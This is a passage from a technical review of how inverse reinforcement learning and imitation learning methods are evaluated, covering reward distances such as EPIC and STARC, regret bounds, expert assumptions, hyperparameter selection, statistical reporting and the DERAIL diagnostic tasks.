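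EPIC lacks this guarantee because its bound depends on the size of the rewards, which may have little to do with what an agent can gain or lose. Suppose two rewards both give 1,000 for an impossible transition but disagree about every possible one. If the coverage includes the impossible transition, its large reward can dominate the correlation and make the two rewards look alike. Skalse and colleagues also give a counterexample for DARD, in which three states follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones, but the DARD distance between them is above zero.

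Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment. For example, a wrong reward causes no loss if the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. STARC avoids this problem by comparing rewards in one environment at a time, so the distance it gives for one environment doesn't carry over to others. In the walled corridor, the STARC distance between the move penalty and the true reward is 0, but the move penalty fails once a pit replaces the wall.

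Skalse and colleagues reply that a researcher can use the transitions of whichever environment she cares about, which is a good answer if she knows them. EPIC could detect the problem in advance, but only if she thinks to include the pit. The EPIC distance is 0.51 when falling into the pit is one of seven equally weighted transitions, but EPIC also gives 0 when the coverage distribution leaves that transition out.

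Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC most similar to them. Using sums of absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. STARC has a clear advantage here, but the test favours it because the agent could make only a small share of the conceivable transitions, while EPIC's coverage gave every state and action equal weight. Another distance, which removed only shaping but gave impossible transitions no weight, did about as well as STARC, so much of the gain may come from ignoring those transitions.

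In continuous tasks, the researcher has to estimate the values, and the errors can be large. On a simulated arm that reaches for a target, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version was 0.90 when it should have been 0, and the distance between the true reward and its negative was 1.71 when it should have been 2. Random noise moves the estimates toward 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. The order was still right, so such estimates can rank several rewards, but a single figure of 0.90 would be hard to interpret.

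### Small average errors and large losses

Instead of using these constructions, a researcher could test the inferred reward as she would any other prediction, by its average error on held-out data. Skalse and colleagues warn that a low error only shows that the reward is accurate on average in the situations the data covers, and an agent that optimises the reward will reach situations outside that data.

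In the earlier corridor example, one reward function adds a bonus of 0.85 to the true reward for each push against the wall. If one in 1,000 recorded moves is such a push, the average error is only 0.85 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00085. But an agent that starts in cell 1 still pushes forever, so its true return is 0, the worst possible result. If pushes were ten times rarer in the data, the average error would be ten times smaller, but the agent would behave just as badly.

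A low average error does become reassuring if the data cover everything well. Suppose the average error is $\epsilon$ and every transition makes up at least a share $p$ of the data. The error on any one transition can then be at most $\epsilon/p$. Over a whole run, no policy's return is wrong by more than $\epsilon/(p(1-\gamma))$. Choosing the best policy by the inferred reward involves two such errors, one for the policy chosen and one for the policy passed over, so

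$$\text{regret}\le\frac{2\epsilon}{p(1-\gamma)}.$$

If each of the corridor's six moves made up a sixth of the data, an average error of 0.00085 would limit regret to about 0.10. If the rarest move made up only 0.001 of the data, the same error would limit regret to 17, which is more than the agent could lose. Expert demonstrations usually contain such rare moves, because a good expert seldom makes the moves that an agent with a wrong reward might make.

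STARC doesn't depend on how often a move appears in the data, so the bonus affects the distance. Using the random policy's values and straight-line distance, the wall-pushing reward is 0.28 from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 2. That seems fairly close for a reward that makes an agent lose everything. This is consistent with the theorem, since the constant $U$ can be well above 1, but it is a reason not to assume that a moderately small distance is safe.

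### Recent uses and revisions

In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) study how to compare rewards when researchers have seen only a few of the possible transitions. In a grid of 100 squares there are at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The three authors argue that EPIC and DARD are too sensitive to transitions missing from the data, and that computing STARC's values can take as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid. Their own distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the standard form so that it tolerates incomplete data. They report that it groups rewards from the same agent more reliably than the older distances.

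The least encouraging recent result for EPIC comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which studied methods that repeatedly revise a reward function. The experimenters measured the distance from each round's best reward to the benchmark's own. The rewards didn't get closer over time, and closeness didn't predict the benchmark score. The rank correlation was −0.08 on simulated robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on movement tasks, though it ranged from −0.4 to +0.4 on individual tasks.

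This doesn't refute the theorem, which guarantees a good result when the distance is very small but doesn't rule one out when the distance is larger. Many rewards can teach a robot to open a drawer. The experimenters also took their transitions from a competent policy, the kind of coverage that made Mirage look perfect. Still, EPIC distances in the ordinary range may be of little help in predicting which reward will train the better agent.

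*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that learns a reward by minimising the EPIC distance. A low EPIC distance on the training transitions is therefore not independent evidence that the learned reward is good.

### When nobody knows the true reward

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends these distances when the data include true rewards, as they usually do in simulations. For instance, *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* uses EPIC to check how much of a hidden reward an observer has recovered, which is possible because the experimenters know the reward they hid. When the expert is a taxi driver or a ship's captain, there is no known true reward to compare against. Muslimani and colleagues therefore chose TAC, which needs a person's preferences between runs instead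 of a true reward.

Gleave and colleagues suggest building a stand-in for the true reward from a large set of human data. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and an inferred reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the inferred reward is within 0.15 of the true one. But nobody can check the first distance, because the true reward can't be written down.

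They also suggest comparing rewards inferred by different methods, arguing that a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be right. Agreement is some evidence if the methods use different data and make different assumptions. But if the methods all learn from the same demonstrations in the walled corridor and prefer simple rewards, they might agree on the move penalty.

Nyanhongo and colleagues used the distance between rewards in a way that requires no true reward. They inferred rewards from the behaviour of several agents, then identified an unknown agent by finding the known agents whose inferred rewards were closest to its own. This tests whether the rewards distinguish one agent from another, but a reward that only recorded each agent's habits could also pass the test.

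## How the expert, the tuning and the statistics affect the scores

Experimenters can measure either regret or the distance between the inferred and true rewards only if they know the true reward, so they usually train the expert themselves. Such an expert may be much easier to learn from than a person. The scores also depend on how the researchers chose each method's settings and how many times they ran it. The table compares the main tests.

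| Test | Demonstrations from | What the experimenters know | Measures | Does a method without an inferred reward reach expert level? | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng's gridworld | Optimal policy | True reward | Return, feature distance | Not without many more demonstrations | No |
| Abbeel and Ng's car simulator | One of the researchers | Intended driving style | Feature totals, videos | Not tested | No |
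| 8-by-8 gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues | Boltzmann-rational agent | True reward, reference posterior | Posterior accuracy, calibration, return | Not tested | No |
| Lunar Lander, Bajgar and colleagues | Boltzmann-rational agent | True reward | Return, held-out likelihood | Yes, with 15 flights | No |
| Highway Env, Bajgar and colleagues | Boltzmann-rational agent | True reward | Return, held-out likelihood | Yes, with three drives | No |
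| Car Racing, Zhu and colleagues | One of the researchers | Game score | Score, share of track covered | Yes, with ten drives | No |
| Pong and Space Invaders, Bajgar and colleagues | Boltzmann-rational agent | Clipped game reward | Score, held-out likelihood | Close to the best method in Pong, but not in Space Invaders | No |

None of these tests changed the conditions, although SQIL's Car Racing test did change the start. Most researchers who trained new agents on a frozen reward used mazes, simulated robots or small random environments instead.

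Whether behavioural cloning reaches expert level depends partly on how researchers prepare the demonstrations. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, note that many papers keep only every $n$th move to make the task harder for cloning, which they think has little practical justification. When they kept every move and chose cloning's settings by the true return, cloning could match the demonstrator in almost all of nine simulated robot tasks.

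### Experts that fit the method's assumptions

Bajgar and colleagues generated their demonstrations with the same Boltzmann formula and $\beta$ that QVIRL assumes. In the gridworlds, they computed the expert's Q-values exactly. In the larger tasks, they took the Q-values from a trained network, so the values may not be quite optimal, but the expert still used them to choose actions as QVIRL assumes.

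This is a sensible way to check a posterior, because if the assumptions are true and the intervals are still too narrow, the method's approximations must be causing the error. But it removes much of what makes people hard to learn from. A Boltzmann-rational expert makes each mistake independently and rarely makes a serious one, whereas a person may make the same serious mistake every time.

People also pause to think. Suppose a person waits four steps before each move, although moving at once would be better, so 80% of the recorded choices are pauses. With two actions and $\beta=2$, the Boltzmann formula fits this only if the Q-value of pausing is higher by log(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.69. More demonstrations would only narrow the estimate around this wrong value. An apprentice that always takes the action with the highest Q-value will then never move, while one that chooses actions in the recorded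 proportions will pause for four steps on average, as the person did.

A wrong $\beta$ does less damage because, with enough data, it only rescales the inferred differences between Q-values and does not change the best action in any state.

A researcher can test how a method copes with wrong assumptions about the expert, and still know the right answer, by training an expert that breaks those assumptions in a known way. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer such a test for a related problem, in which the reward is known and the method has to infer the limits that the expert obeys. They argue that human driving data can't serve as the expert demonstrations because nobody knows exactly which limits human drivers observe. They therefore built a simulator from recorded highway traffic and trained artificial drivers to respect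 chosen limits on speed and distance. An experimenter can leave out the drives in which a driver breaks a limit, or include them to measure how much they mislead the method.

The argument against human data applies to checking the inferred limits, but researchers can still use such data to check predictions of what people will do, as Snoswell and colleagues did with taxi routes.

### Artificial and human demonstrations

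Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested whether conclusions from artificial demonstrations hold for human ones. They trained over 500,000 agents on simulated robot tasks, randomly varying more than 50 design choices. Two of the tasks, in which a robot hand had to open a door or hammer in a nail, had demonstrations from both a trained agent and a person.

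The best formula for turning the classifier's output into a reward depended on who had given the demonstrations. For the trained agent it was AIRL's, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, and for the person it was GAIL's, $-\log(1-D)$. With an ideal classifier, for which $D=p/(p+q)$ when a move has a share $p$ of the expert's moves and $q$ of the apprentice's, the two formulas become

$$\log\frac pq\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log\left(1+\frac pq\right).$$

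Suppose the apprentice makes a move 1% of the time and the person makes it 0.001% of the time. AIRL's formula gives the move a reward of −6.9, while GAIL's gives it 0.001. If the person never makes the move, AIRL's penalty is infinite and GAIL's reward is zero.

Orsini and colleagues suspect that unlimited penalties are harmful when the apprentice can't behave exactly like the demonstrator. It couldn't in these tasks, because the person decided when the task was finished, while the apprentice always had to continue for 200 steps. Some demonstrations were longer than that, so the apprentice would have had to work faster than the person to complete the same movements.

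Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller classifiers and stronger measures against overfitting. Showing the classifier the expert's actions as well as the states improved the results in most tasks with artificial experts but worsened them with human demonstrations.

The experimenters scored all of this by the environment's reward, which isn't exactly what the person was aiming for. For example, the reward is highest when the door is fully open, but the person might stop slightly earlier. Some of the hammering demonstrations had such low returns that Orsini and colleagues suspect they were failures.

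They conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, although they acknowledge that two tasks are too few for general conclusions. I think part of the difference may come from how the data were collected, because an artificial expert that could stop at any time might have caused some of the same problems. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that QVIRL's advantage with few demonstrations in Lunar Lander would hold with human pilots.

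The study also shows how choosing a design by the apprentice's return can make the inferred reward worse. Including the apprentice's action probability in the discriminator, as AIRL does, significantly lowered the apprentice's return in these tests, mainly because it worked badly with one of the reinforcement learning algorithms. A researcher interested only in return would leave it out. But Orsini and colleagues point out that AIRL's inventors changed the discriminator to recover transferable rewards, which these tests didn't measure.

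### Settings chosen with the hidden reward

Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings the researcher chooses, such as the learning rate. Researchers often try many combinations and keep the one with the highest true return. But the method is supposed to work without the true reward, and as Hussenot and colleagues observe, anyone who had that reward could train an agent on it directly.

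*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) follows the usual practice. For each combination of settings, the experimenters evaluated the apprentice ten times during training, averaged its true reward over ten attempts each time, and kept the highest average. They then chose the settings with the highest figure. This method uses the true reward and also favours settings with erratic results. If an apprentice doesn't improve between evaluations and its averages vary independently, following a normal distribution, the highest of the ten will be about 1.5 standard errors above its real level.

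Bajgar and colleagues did much less tuning. Before the runs they report, they adjusted only the learning rate and one other training parameter, with at most five tries for each. But in Lunar Lander and Highway Env they also set the initial spread of QVIRL's prior to roughly match the size of the rewards. Training could then adjust the spread, but a researcher studying human drivers wouldn't know the size of the rewards and so couldn't choose the initial value this way.

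Hussenot and colleagues tested ways to choose settings without the true reward. They trained over 10,000 agents with behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation, and a method called PWIL, which brings the apprentice's states and actions closer to the expert's. They then simulated a researcher who tries 25 combinations of settings, picks the apprentice that looks best by some other measure, and only afterwards learns its true return. The measures were:

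- the difference between the apprentice's and the expert's actions in the demonstrated states;
- the Wasserstein distance between the states each of them visits;
- how unfamiliar the apprentice's states look to a network trained on the demonstrations;
- the return under the inferred reward, for the two methods that have one.

Choosing by the distance between visited states worked best. When the simulated researcher used it to choose the method as well as the settings, the apprentice scored about as well as the demonstrator on average. The difference in actions was a worse guide, because it doesn't account for where the apprentice's mistakes lead. Using it also tended to favour behavioural cloning even when another method had a higher return, probably because cloning is trained to minimise that difference. Comparing the apprentice with held-out demonstrations instead of the training ones had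 little effect.

The return under the inferred reward was usually the worst measure. In adversarial imitation the reward keeps changing, so 100 points in one run may mean something quite different from 100 points in another.

A researcher can also tune a method on a task with a known reward and reuse the settings on other tasks. The table shows the results with settings tuned on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and a score of 1 matches the average demonstration.

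| Task | Cloning, tuned on this task | Cloning, tuned on Hopper | Adversarial, tuned on this task | Adversarial, tuned on Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| Hammer | 1.24 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 0.13 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.12 |
| Humanoid | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.06 |
| Walker | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.01 | 0.54 |

Adversarial imitation beats cloning on four of these five tasks with settings tuned on each task, but loses on all five with settings tuned on Hopper. Hopper was the worst source of settings for adversarial imitation, which averaged 0.24 on the other eight tasks. With settings from a task in which a robot hand moves an object, it averaged 0.78. For cloning, according to the paper's text, settings carry over well from the robot-hand tasks to the walking and running tasks but not the other way round, while the paper's figures show the opposite.

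Some scores in the table are above 1, although the methods were only meant to copy the demonstrator. Hussenot and colleagues attribute such scores to selection by the true return.

The paper's best measure solves only part of the problem for apprenticeship learning. It selects apprentices that go where the expert goes, but the reward inferred for such an apprentice may still be useless to a new agent. All the demonstrators were trained agents, and the right settings may be different for human data. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) hints at this: for the task of moving an object with a robot hand, it sets one parameter to 3 when part of the data comes from people and to 30 when that part comes from a cloned policy.

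### Differences that could be due to chance

Two runs of the same method can end with very different scores because of random starting weights and random events during training. Published tables usually give a standard error, which estimates how much the average score would vary if the experimenters repeated the whole set of runs.

In Space Invaders, Bajgar and colleagues report 740 ± 31 for IQ-Learn and 597 ± 48 for behavioural cloning. With many runs, the 95% interval for the difference would be

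$$(740-597)\pm1.96\sqrt{31^2+48^2}=143\pm112,$$

or from 31 to 255. IQ-Learn would almost certainly be better, though it would be unclear by how much. But standard errors are themselves unreliable when there are few runs, so the multiplier has to be larger. With three runs of each method it would be about 3 instead of 1.96, and the interval would stretch from −27 to 313. The paper doesn't give the number of runs for Atari, so a reader can't tell which interval applies.

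Comparing all four methods in the table also means making six pairwise comparisons. If there were no real differences and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 30%.

An average can also be far from every individual score. AVRIL's score in Pong was −5.2 ± 9.7. Suppose AVRIL won two of five runs with a score of 19 and lost the other three with −21. The average would be −5.0 and the standard error 9.8, almost exactly the published figures, even though no run scored near −5. The usual 95% interval for five runs would be from −32 to 22, although a game of Pong can't end below −21 or above 21. Listing the individual scores would be more informative.

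Brown and colleagues reported the best of three runs for T-REX in Atari. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so their figures can't be compared directly with another method's average.

Separate standard errors can also make the difference between two methods look less certain than it is. In the 8-by-8 gridworlds, ValueWalk's normalised return was 75.4 ± 1.8 and QVIRL's was 70.8 ± 2.1. If these are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference is −0.8 to 10.0, so the methods might be equally good. But both methods were tested on the same 100 grids, some of which are harder for every method. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5 across grids, the interval would be 0.7 to 8.5. Subtracting the scores grid by grid and reporting the standard error of the differences would settle this.

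### Small tasks that isolate a fault

Even a precise average doesn't show why a method failed, so Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) designed *DERAIL*, a set of simple tasks that each test for one problem. They ran every algorithm 15 times on each task it could handle, reported 95% intervals, and mostly used untuned default settings. The table lists some of the tasks.

| Task | What it tests | Main result |
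|---|---|---|
| Risky path | Moves with random outcomes | Maximum-entropy IRL did badly, but a later version of it did well |
| Noisy observations | Ignoring 20 irrelevant numbers | Cloning was almost optimal |
| Largest sum | Coping with 50 inputs | Cloning matched the expert, and most other methods didn't |
| Parabola | Following a new curve in each episode | Cloning was close to random, and most other methods did well |
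| Sorting | Putting four numbers in order | Cloning failed, and most other methods did fairly well |
| Changed start | Starting where the expert never went | Only learning from preferences succeeded |

The risky path test can expose a wrong model of the expert. A safe route reaches the goal in two steps. A shortcut takes one step, but half the time it leads to a state with a reward of −100. Maximum-entropy IRL, in its original form, assumes that a run's probability is proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is its total reward. The goal gives 1 point per step, so a successful shortcut earns 1 point more than the safe route, and under this model it is 2.7 times as likely. That would make sense only if the expert could control where the shortcut leads. The later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, accounts for the expert's lack of control over chance outcomes.

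In the changed-start task, the expert chooses right twice and reaches the best of four end points. The learner starts on the left branch, where going left earns 1 and going right loses 1. Methods whose reward depended on the action did worse than random because they had learned to reward going right. Those with a state-only reward did about as well as random. A better algorithm could not fix this, since the demonstrations contain no information about the left branch. A learner that could request comparisons between pairs of runs had no difficulty.

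Different implementations of the same algorithm also gave opposite results. Two versions of GAIL matched the expert when longer episodes were better and did worse than random when shorter ones were better, and a third version did the reverse. One version of AIRL came close to the expert on the parabola, while another did worse than random. So when researchers report that their method beats GAIL or AIRL, the result may depend on which implementation they used. Freire and colleagues didn't tune the settings, so some of these differences may come from the default settings rather than the code itself.

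The tasks run quickly, so a programmer can use them to test a fix to an algorithm. For example, when Freire and colleagues made a preference-learning method act at random 10% of the time while it collected runs to compare, its scores on every task stayed about the same or improved.

A method could still pass most of these tests and do badly with human demonstrations. The experts were optimal, and the algorithms received 500,000 steps of demonstration, as many as they had for training. Freire and colleagues also scored the learned policies, so a method that learned a poor reward but a good policy would receive a perfect score.
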